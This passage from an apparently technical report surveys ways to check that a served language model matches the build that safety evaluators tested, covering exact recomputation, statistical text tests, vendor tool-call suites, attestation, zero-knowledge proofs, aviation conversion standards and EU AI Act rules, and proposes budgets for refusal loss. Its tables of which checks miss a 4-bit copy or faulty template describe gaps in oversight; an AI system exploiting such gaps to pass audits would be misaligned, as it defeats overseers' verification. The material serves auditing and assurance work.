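When these were held constant, unmodified copies of vLLM and transformers gave bit-identical results, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were some kernels for integer-quantized weights, in which cores add their results in whatever order they finish. Qwen3-8B in GPTQ format gave repeatable results with one kernel but not with another. The number of other requests in the batch affected the rounding, but their content never did.

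Cankaya also compared seven types of GPU. Two versions of the A100 gave identical results, and so did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200, but chips from different groups did not. An auditor without the right chip could use Cankaya's emulator, a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding the chip does. On an A100, for example, the matrix unit adds eight products to a running total at once. It lines the numbers up with the largest of them, cuts off the digits that don't fit, and adds what remains. The chip also computes exponentials using a slightly inexact built-in table, so Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input.

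For Qwen3-4B, the emulator matched the part of a layer that follows attention on four types of GPU, and the complete model on an A100. It still fails on some short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's library uses an undocumented kernel. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from manufacturers other than Nvidia.

When a computation can be repeated exactly, its rounding can identify the set-up that produced it. In the earlier three-digit example, an idle server computed logits of 12.5 for "Sorry" and 12.4 for "Sure", and a busy one computed 12.4 and 12.5. If a provider reports that the server was idle but its records contain 12.4 and 12.5, the report is wrong. A real model rounds billions of times before its last activation, and the results depend on the weights, the number format and the kernels. Two different set-ups are therefore very unlikely to agree in every bit on a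 long text, although neighbouring batch sizes sometimes do. The provider needs to store only a hash of the last activations, a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes.

The fingerprint is much coarser if the auditor uses a different chip without the emulator. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, mixing up AWQ and GPTQ weights made about 27 times as large a difference as the change of chip did. A wrong batch size had no distinguishable effect.

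Auditors can save work by checking a random sample. If 0.1% of a provider's records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya's estimates imply that emulating 3,200 requests would occupy at least 30 server processors for a day.

Passing the check shows that the declared weights and software produced the recorded results for the sampled requests. A 4-bit copy passes if the provider declares it, but the auditor still doesn't know whether it refuses as often as the original. The check also misses faults in the chat template if it starts from the token IDs given to the model rather than from the user's conversation.

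If the server samples its tokens, the auditor needs the random numbers too. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the server picks "Sorry" whenever its random number is below 0.6. If the number was 0.3, "Sure" is an error, but an auditor who doesn't know the number can't rule out either word. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes checking an output against a known random seed from checking whether many outputs fit the model's probabilities.

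### Comparing text with a reference model

The second kind of check needs no cooperation from the provider. The auditor collects ordinary answers from the API and checks whether the claimed model could plausibly have written them all. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two samples of text come from the same distribution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead ranks each API answer against answers the auditor generates locally. If both come from the same model, every rank should be equally common.

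Honest providers choose different temperatures, add their own system prompts and penalize repetition, usually without documenting it, which makes it harder to check which model they are running. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these choices. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights and about 200 answers from the API.

The test uses *surprisal*, which is −ln(p) for a token to which the claimed model gives probability p. For each answer, the auditor computes

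z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of surprisal)

where the sums run over the answer's tokens. Suppose that at each of 100 positions the claimed model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. A typical answer would contain about 10 of the rarer tokens, with a standard deviation of 3. An answer with 20 of them has z = (20 − 10)/3 ≈ 3.3, which is suspicious.

The same answer would be unremarkable if the provider had only raised the temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, the rarer token's probability is about 19%, and the answer has z ≈ 0.3. Mei and colleagues therefore find the single temperature that brings the sum of the z values for all 200 answers closest to zero, then count the answers that still have z above 3. This works because a changed temperature affects every answer, while a substitute model that writes only a few answers produces unusual z values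 in just those few.

The threshold was set using honest answers generated under 16 to 19 configurations. It is a count of atypical answers that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time under any of these configurations. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test raises an alarm if more than seven of the 200 are atypical.

On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The table shows how often the test caught a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of requests.

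| Substitute model | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took at most about eight minutes on one GPU. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. When it came from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected it in long answers, even when the older release generated a quarter of them.

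A pass is weak evidence about quantization, because Mei and colleagues counted 8-bit and 4-bit weights as honest configurations. Their prompts were ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, so a pass is also weak evidence about harmful requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests for quantization directly. If a provider served a 4-bit copy for one request in ten, an auditor would need about 86 queries to detect it for a 0.6-billion-weight model and about 30 for a 4-billion-weight model.

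A test based only on surprisal can also miss a change that matters for safety. Suppose the reference build begins its answers to a certain request with "Sure" half the time, "Sorry" a quarter of the time and "Well" a quarter of the time. The deployed build uses "Sure" and "Well" half the time each, and never "Sorry". Under the reference build, the surprisal is 0.69 for "Sure" and 1.39 for each of the others, so both builds produce each value half the time and the test can't distinguish them at this token.

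Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their surprisal measure. They also send the same request many times and count how often each kind of answer comes back, which would expose the missing "Sorry". They warn that comparing text can show that a service doesn't match the claim, but not which part of the claim is false or whether anyone falsified it on purpose.

Some APIs also report the log probabilities of their tokens, which makes changes over time much easier to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token repeatedly and averages its log probability. The test detected a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It can show that the model has changed since the previous check, but an auditor needs other evidence of which model was running at that check.

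### Moonshot's tests of its providers

A developer can also test whether other companies' copies of its model work properly. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many providers serve them. It began comparing these services with its own API after complaints about unreliable tool calls, which a model uses to have other software do something such as run a search. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes the test, which sends each provider the same 4,000 requests and computes two figures.

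One figure shows whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's:

F1 = 2 × requests where both call a tool / (Moonshot's calls + provider's calls)

For example, if Moonshot's model calls a tool on 100 requests and the provider's model calls one on 80, with 70 requests in common, F1 is (2 × 70)/(100 + 80), or 78%. The other figure is the share of the provider's tool calls that have the correct format.

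Because the models sample their answers, even Moonshot's own API doesn't score 100% when Moonshot runs it again. For Kimi K2 0905, repeated runs scored 84% on average and 82.71% at worst, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The repeated runs serve as a baseline, like Kaya's 8-bit builds. Some of the results from November 2025 were:

| Provider | F1 | Correctly formatted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
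| Together | At least 80% | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Groq's calls were all well formed, but they came on different requests than Moonshot's did. Together's calls came on roughly the right requests, but more than a quarter were malformed. Moonshot set the threshold at 73% for the newer Kimi K2 Thinking, and two of the 13 outside services fell below it.

A poor score doesn't show that a provider changed the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the published Kimi K2 weights produced only 218 valid tool calls when run in vLLM, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. vLLM had left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. It had also inserted stray code into some prompts and discarded some usable calls because their labels were slightly unusual. Fixing the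 prompt template raised valid calls to about 1,000 with the same weights.

Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's API prevents these with a separate component that restricts which tokens the model can output. Moonshot's benchmark scores therefore depend partly on software that doesn't come with the weights.

Moonshot released a broader suite with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported for K2 Thinking came from wrong sampling settings, so the suite first checks that the provider enforces the right ones. It then tests the model on reading text in images, answering questions about pictures, solving competition mathematics problems, calling tools and programming. The mathematics problems require very long answers, which can expose cache faults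 and quantization damage that short tests miss. Moonshot's own API scored 98.4% on them. The suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

None of the six tests measures refusals. A pass is good evidence that a provider's copy is about as capable as the original, but Kadadekar's quantized models show that a copy can keep its text quality and lose many of its refusals. Moonshot's method would work just as well if it used harmful requests and measured refusals instead of tool calls.

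### Signed reports of what a server loaded

Attestation checks the file itself. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the hardware that protects a program from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. The check has four steps:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the server program as it loads.
2. The server program computes a hash of the model's weights.
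3. The hardware signs both hashes with a key tied to the chip.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once, at startup, and refers to the result in every later report, so the server doesn't have to hash them for every answer.

If the hashes match, the server loaded the same file as the evaluators, bit for bit. This test is stricter than a safety claim needs, because a 4-bit copy of the model would fail it even if it refused exactly the same requests. But a matching hash doesn't show that the chip calculates correctly. It also doesn't show that the template and settings are right, unless the report covers them too.

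A customer also can't tell from a hash how a model behaves. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that when the weights are secret, a customer learns only that something with a certain hash is running. Imamura proposes running the safety test inside a trusted environment as well, and signing the score together with the hash of the weights. A customer who later sees the same hash on a server can match the model on that server to the score. So far, Imamura has built this only for a security scan of Python code.

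A developer could run many such tests and publish the best result, so Imamura advises customers to specify the test they require. Attestation also requires trusting the hardware, and someone with physical access to a machine may be able to forge its reports. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party host the machine that runs the tests.

Protection now slows a server only slightly when the software is configured well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with protection on and off. Protection reduced the amount of text the server produced by about 1% to 3% when they configured the software well, and by 30% to 40% when they didn't. They didn't measure startup or attestation time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead under 7% for a Llama model with eight billion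 weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

### Proving that an answer came from the model

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. In *NanoZK* (2026), the customer also compares the commitment with the one for the announced model, since otherwise the proof could be about any model.

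Producing a proof takes much longer than checking one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) proves runs of Qwen2.5-32B in 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token, or about 0.02 seconds per token. That is 40 to 64 times less per weight than zkLLM, partly because of a faster GPU. Sable also doesn't yet hide the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that published systems take 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Where a comparison was available, proving took 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model normally.

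The auditor has to check which function the proof covers. Proof systems often use whole-number arithmetic, so developers first convert the model to fixed point. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) compared a fixed-point version of TinyLlama with the floating-point original on 334,705 tokens of text. The two versions had the same most probable token only about 85% of the time. Even if a proof about the fixed-point version is flawless, a separate argument is needed to apply the original's safety evidence to that version. Sable's proofs specify every rounding, so it is clear what the machine should have computed, but the evaluators' evidence applies directly only if they tested a build with the same arithmetic.

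Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only part of each calculation. The provider commits to the intermediate results of every part, and the customer then chooses some parts at random for the provider to prove. For TinyLlama, proving all 47 parts took 1,256 seconds, and proving seven took 277. For Llama-2-70B, they proved five of 163 parts. These were the first and last, which they always include, and three chosen at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 were false, the check would have a 1.9% chance of catching it.

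### Which check would notice

The table shows four of these checks applied to machines that a provider might present as the verified model, assuming that the auditor has the original weights and tries to reproduce the reference build's results.

| What the provider runs | Hash of the weights | Exact re-computation | Mei and colleagues' text test | Moonshot's suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-bit copy | Notices | Notices | Usually passes it | Notices only if abilities suffer |
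| The original weights with a faulty chat template | Passes it | Notices if the auditor starts from the conversation | May notice | Notices if tool calls suffer, as in vLLM's case |
| The original weights on another generation of chip | Passes it | Notices, unless the auditor allows for the chip | Should pass it | Should pass it |
| An exact copy of the reference build, which has a weakness the evaluators missed | Passes it | Passes it | Should pass it | Should pass it |

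A build that triggers an alarm may therefore still be safe. The 4-bit copy might refuse harmful requests as reliably as the original, which the auditor can test by giving both models the same requests. The exact copy is more worrying, because these checks don't test whether the evaluators' original finding was right.

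## What aviation and EU rules ask of a converted model

An auditor who finds that a deployed build differs from the reference build still has to decide whether the difference is acceptable. Aviation engineers face a similar problem when they train a neural network on ordinary computers and then install it on a flight computer. Their criterion is the most explicit so far. EU rules for general-purpose AI also address models that resemble an evaluated one, but much less precisely.

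### From the trained model to the aircraft

Two standards organisations, EUROCAE and SAE International, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write guidance on machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. Its main standard has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, explain the draft's approach, which involves three objects:

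- The *trained model* is the network in the software where engineers trained and tested it. It corresponds to the reference build.
- The *model description* is a complete and unambiguous account of what the network computes, without anything that only training needs.
- The *target model* is the network as implemented, together with its hardware, software and configuration. It corresponds to the deployed build.

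Engineers verify the trained model, write a description of it, and build the target model from that description. The target model has to preserve the description's meaning, a requirement the standard calls *semantics preservation*. If it does, the properties the engineers verified should also hold for the target model.

The description is necessary because two programs can read the same network differently. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, give an example from image networks. An operation called max pooling shrinks a grid of numbers by keeping the largest number in each small window. If the windows don't fit the grid exactly, the software pads the edges with blanks. Keras, a popular training framework, pads only the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch pads all four. Suppose the grid is 3 by 3 and the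 windows are 2 by 2:

| Input | Keras pads right and bottom | PyTorch pads all sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 5 6 | 1 3 |
| 4 5 6 | 8 9 | 7 9 |
| 7 8 9 | | |

An engineer who moved the weights from one framework to the other and specified only "max pooling with padding" would get a different network, even though the weights were identical.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out related objectives in a concept paper on machine learning. A company seeking approval has to decide in advance how far the converted model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. It then has to identify every conversion and optimisation and check how each affects the model's behaviour. If an optimisation changes the behaviour, engineers return it to the training phase and verify the changed model there. The company also has to assess how the training computer differs from the target platform,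 for example in its mathematical libraries, unless it repeats the complete verification on the target.

Besides the comparison, EASA requires the company to run the converted model on the test data and check how it performs with sensor noise and in unusual conditions.

None of this is settled. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of December 31, 2026. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give an earlier target of June and mention about 1,800 comments from one ballot. EASA's concept paper is guidance, and its second issue dates from March 2024. EASA has since proposed standards on AI trustworthiness, in November 2025, and a third issue of the concept paper, in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on the proposed standards closed in March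 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is to adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

The first issue of ED-324 will also be limited to models that learn from examples with known answers and don't change after deployment. It will apply only where a failure would be no worse than "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A chat model trained partly by reinforcement learning would fall outside its scope.

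### Four levels of description

A description can leave more or less open. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which adds detail to the one before.

| Level | What the description adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics | "Add these numbers" |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result doesn't fit | The numbers are 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, and the description states what 127 + 1 gives |
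| SL2 | The order of every operation, and the formulas that approximate functions such as exp | "Add from left to right" |
| SL3 | The hardware unit and storage for each operation, and the rounding rule | "Multiply and add in one step, and round once" |

SL0 describes the abstract model. A target model that matches the trained model at SL3 gives bit-exact results.

The example at SL3 matters because many chips can multiply and add in a single step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. A compiler may choose either method, so a description that stops at SL2 allows both results.

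Gauffriau and colleagues read the draft standard as requiring the aircraft to reproduce the trained model's execution exactly. Valot and colleagues think this would take too much work, because engineers would have to reverse-engineer one version of a training framework that keeps changing. They propose instead to match the description at a lower level and show that the remaining differences are too small to matter. EASA also allows differences within tolerances.

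Even the lower levels are hard to reach with existing tools. Valot and colleagues wrote their descriptions in ONNX, a widely used file format for neural networks. They report that ONNX sometimes omits critical details of an operation and doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. A separate working group has started work on a stricter version for safety-critical uses.

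### An error budget

The central idea of Valot and colleagues is to verify the trained model against a stricter limit than the aircraft needs, and to let the conversion use up the difference. Let R be the largest error that the requirement allows, g the budget set aside for the conversion, and ε the largest permitted difference between the outputs of the two models. The rule is:

If the trained model's error is at most R − g, and its outputs never differ from the target model's by more than ε, then the target model's error is at most R.

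An engineer has to choose ε so that it can't use up more than g. This is easy for the average error. If no output moves by more than ε, the average error can't grow by more than ε, so g = ε.

Valot and colleagues applied the rule to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. It reads 20 measurements at each of 16 moments and outputs one number. They compared its estimates with the true values on 4,288 test samples, using eight measures of error. Four of them are:

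| Measure | Trained model | Requirement | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | At most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Average error | 0.053 | At most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Average squared error | 0.005 | At most 0.006 | 0.014 |
| R² | 0.841 | At least 0.83 | 0.008 |

R² is the share of the variation in the true weights that the model accounts for. The R² requirement allows the smallest ε, 0.008, so Valot and colleagues used that value for the whole model. They then ran the network in several number formats and recorded the largest difference from the trained 32-bit floating-point model.

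| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| FP16 | 0.003 | Yes |
| BF16 | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

BF16 failed even though it uses as many bits as FP16 and more than the 14-bit integers that passed. It uses more of its bits than FP16 does for range, which a weight estimate doesn't need, and so has fewer left for precision.

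A format that passes for one network may fail for another. In a second test, on a network that computes the loads on an aircraft, the strictest requirement gave an ε of 0.015. FP16 and 16-bit integers passed again, but 14-bit integers failed.

The method also lets separate teams verify the trained model and build the target model. The team that verifies the trained model needs its true weights, but the team that builds the target model needs only ε and a set of the trained model's outputs.

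### Weak points in the budget

One of the formulas behind ε = 0.008 isn't safe in the worst case. For the average squared error, Valot and colleagues use

g = ε² + 2ε × |bias|

where the bias is the average error with its sign, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. The formula for R² divides the same expression by the variance of the true values. Suppose the true value is 0 for two samples, and the trained model outputs 0.1 and −0.1. The bias is 0 and the average squared error is 0.01. If the target model outputs 0.11 and −0.11, no output has moved by more than 0.01, so the formula allows for a rise of only 0.0001. The average squared error has actually risen to 0.0121, a rise of 0.0021.

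Replacing the bias with the average size of the errors corrects the formula, and gives exactly 0.0021 in this example. For the weight estimator, it would reduce ε from 0.008 to about 0.003. The 32-bit versions and the 14-bit and 16-bit integers would still pass, but FP16 would be borderline. FP16 may well satisfy the requirement in practice, because rounding errors are unlikely to add to the model's own errors on every sample. The engineers could check by computing R² for the FP16 version directly, but the budget was meant to make that unnecessary.

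A more general weakness is that Valot and colleagues checked ε only on the test samples, and another input could produce a larger difference. They acknowledge this and suggest either proving that the difference never exceeds ε or limiting the probability that it does. If all 4,288 samples stay within ε, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.07% of inputs exceed it, provided the samples resemble the inputs in real flights. A proof would remove this condition, and error limits like those Murray derived for image classifiers might provide such a proof.

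The hardware tests were also limited. Only the 32-bit versions ran on the embedded processor, with compiler optimisations switched off, while the lower-precision formats ran on an ordinary server. EASA notes that GPUs, which run most language models, will need their own guidance, partly because the order of their operations can vary.

### Models that resemble an evaluated one

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for systems used in risky settings. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety and security chapter covers *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model.

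Under the Code, one model can have many versions, for example with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. When developers assess a systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that contribute to that risk, including the most advanced ones and those that many people use. If a developer evaluates a 16-bit build but serves most of its users a 4-bit one, this definition seems to cover the 4-bit build. But quantization isn't among the Code's examples of what makes versions different, so a developer could overlook the 4-bit build.

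A model can also get lighter treatment if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*. A reference model must normally have passed the full risk assessment, and the developer must have sent its report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can qualify without meeting these requirements. In either case, the developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

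The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
3. There are no known differences, for example in architecture, behavioural tendencies or safety measures, that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

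The benchmark condition treats a less capable model as safer, so a converted model can lose any amount of ability and still pass. This makes sense for help with weapons, because a weaker model can help less. An aviation engineer, however, would reject a converted model whose outputs had moved too far in *either* direction.

This can be a problem for refusals. A quantized build that lost many refusals but kept its text quality, as several of Kadadekar's did, could easily pass the benchmark condition. Only the condition on known differences could then rule it out, and a developer who had never compared the two builds' refusals wouldn't know of any difference. The developer could still "reasonably expect" one, given the published evidence on quantization, but the Code doesn't require a refusal test in this comparison.

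The Code does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors and gaps in what the developer knows about the reference. This margin resembles the aviation budget g, but the Code gives no number for it and no formula for calculating one.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the provision using the example of a developer that releases three Claude-like models of different sizes at once. If the developer shows that the largest, Opus, is safe and applies similar safety measures to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two. This is a reasonable way to save effort when assessing what the models can do, but it is riskier for refusals if the smaller models are distilled from the largest, because a distilled model can fail to refuse requests that its teacher refuses.

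### When testing starts again

The Code has two tiers of testing. Developers carry out lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as a date, a stage of development, an amount of computation or a change in who has access. They carry out the full assessment before release and again under conditions the Code sets out, but they needn't repeat parts that are still appropriate. The lighter evaluations can also lead to a broader or full assessment.

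The Code's examples of triggers don't include a change of number format or inference engine. A developer could easily add such a change as a trigger, and the Code's standards for evaluations give it a reason to. Under those standards, evaluators can show that their results apply outside the laboratory by documenting how the test environment differs from real use, which is close to EASA's objective on platform differences. The standards also say that developers should consider the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

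Outside evaluators may test a build that few users see. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the testing of models from eight developers with the Code's requirements, which include giving independent evaluators access to the model's logits and activations, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. It makes sense to test that version for dangerous abilities, because doing so shows what someone could get out of the model after defeating its safeguards. But its refusal rate is a poor guide to the public version's, because the public version has safeguards that are meant to make it refuse more.

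The eight entries are also product names, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A product name doesn't identify the build that produced the evidence, and it stays the same when a server gets new software. After its faults in 2025, Anthropic adopted continuous evaluations on the servers that users reach. These evaluations deal with such changes better than a single test before release.

### Substantial modification

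The AI Act has a different test for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and medicine. As adopted in 2024, it defines a *substantial modification* as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, and a company that makes one to somebody else's system takes on the provider's legal duties.

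Whether a conversion meets the definition depends on its effects, not on the number of bits or altered weights. An unplanned conversion to 4 bits could count if it made a hiring system much less accurate, but probably wouldn't if the system's behaviour barely changed. A company therefore has to compare the builds to find out whether the law requires it to assess the system again, and the definition doesn't specify how much difference is acceptable.

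A provider that intends to offer a 4-bit build could include that build in the original assessment, giving the provider evidence about it from the start.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the EU's AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It delays the obligations for many high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the amendments keep the Act's risk-based approach and mainly concern deadlines and the powers of supervisory authorities. The regulation also amends the EU's basic aviation law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). EASA wrote its proposed AI standards in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so the two sets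 of rules may eventually converge.

### Giving refusals a budget

The aviation rule can work for a language model if someone first states a requirement. Suppose a developer requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of harmful requests, and the reference build refuses 98%. The conversion may then lower the refusal rate by at most three percentage points.

The direct way to use it is a paired comparison. Suppose both builds receive the same 1,000 requests. The deployed build complies with 20 that the reference build refused and refuses 5 that the reference build complied with, so its refusal rate is 1.5 points lower. The 95% interval for that loss runs from about 0.5 to 2.5 points, which fits within the budget. This calculation treats the 98% as exact, but uncertainty about that figure would also use up part of the budget.

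A team could also follow Valot and colleagues more closely and limit how much the outputs may change. For classifiers, they propose shifting every logit by ε in the least favourable direction, counting how many answers stay correct, and repeating this for different values of ε. The largest ε at which the classifier still meets the requirement becomes the limit. This applies the 2ε rule to a whole test set.

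For refusals, the team would find the step in each answer where the top token's lead is smallest. Suppose the reference build, using greedy decoding, refuses 98 of 100 requests, and the four most fragile refusals have smallest leads of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The requirement allows three refusals to be lost, so the fourth must hold. 2ε must therefore be less than 0.9, and ε less than 0.45. The team would then feed the text of the 98 refusals to the deployed build and check that every logit differs from the reference by less than 0.45.

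This check doesn't need a judge to decide which answers are harmful, and unreliable judges caused much of the disagreement between the audits of quantized models. But it is stricter than necessary, because it counts even a harmless change of wording as a lost refusal. A conversion that fails may still be safe, and the paired comparison can then determine whether it is. A small change of arithmetic has a good chance of passing, while rounding to 4 bits could easily fail.

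Other parts of the aviation method can be applied to language models without any mathematics. A description of a language model would have to include the tokenizer, chat template and sampling settings as well as the network. Engineers could have checked against such a description when Ollama added a repetition penalty or vLLM left a marker out of Kimi's prompts. EASA's rule that an optimisation must go back for verification if it changes the model's behaviour also suits language models, for example when someone distils a model or adjusts a quantized build to refuse more.

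The requirement on inputs is the hardest to transfer to a chat model. EASA expects a company to state the range of conditions in which its model will operate, and the test data have to cover that range. A weight estimator receives 20 measurements from sensors, and nobody is trying to make it fail. A chat model can receive any text, including prompts designed to exploit a difference between two builds. A budget that holds for 1,000 ordinary harmful requests therefore supports a claim only about requests of that kind. To cover jailbreaks, the developer needs a separate requirement and a separate budget, with tests that include attacks designed against the deployed build.

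A budget also requires a stated minimum, whether for ordinary requests or for attacks. Developers who follow the Code already have to write down their criteria for judging a systemic risk acceptable. Before anyone builds the converted model, developers could add a minimum refusal rate and the share of the margin that a conversion may use.
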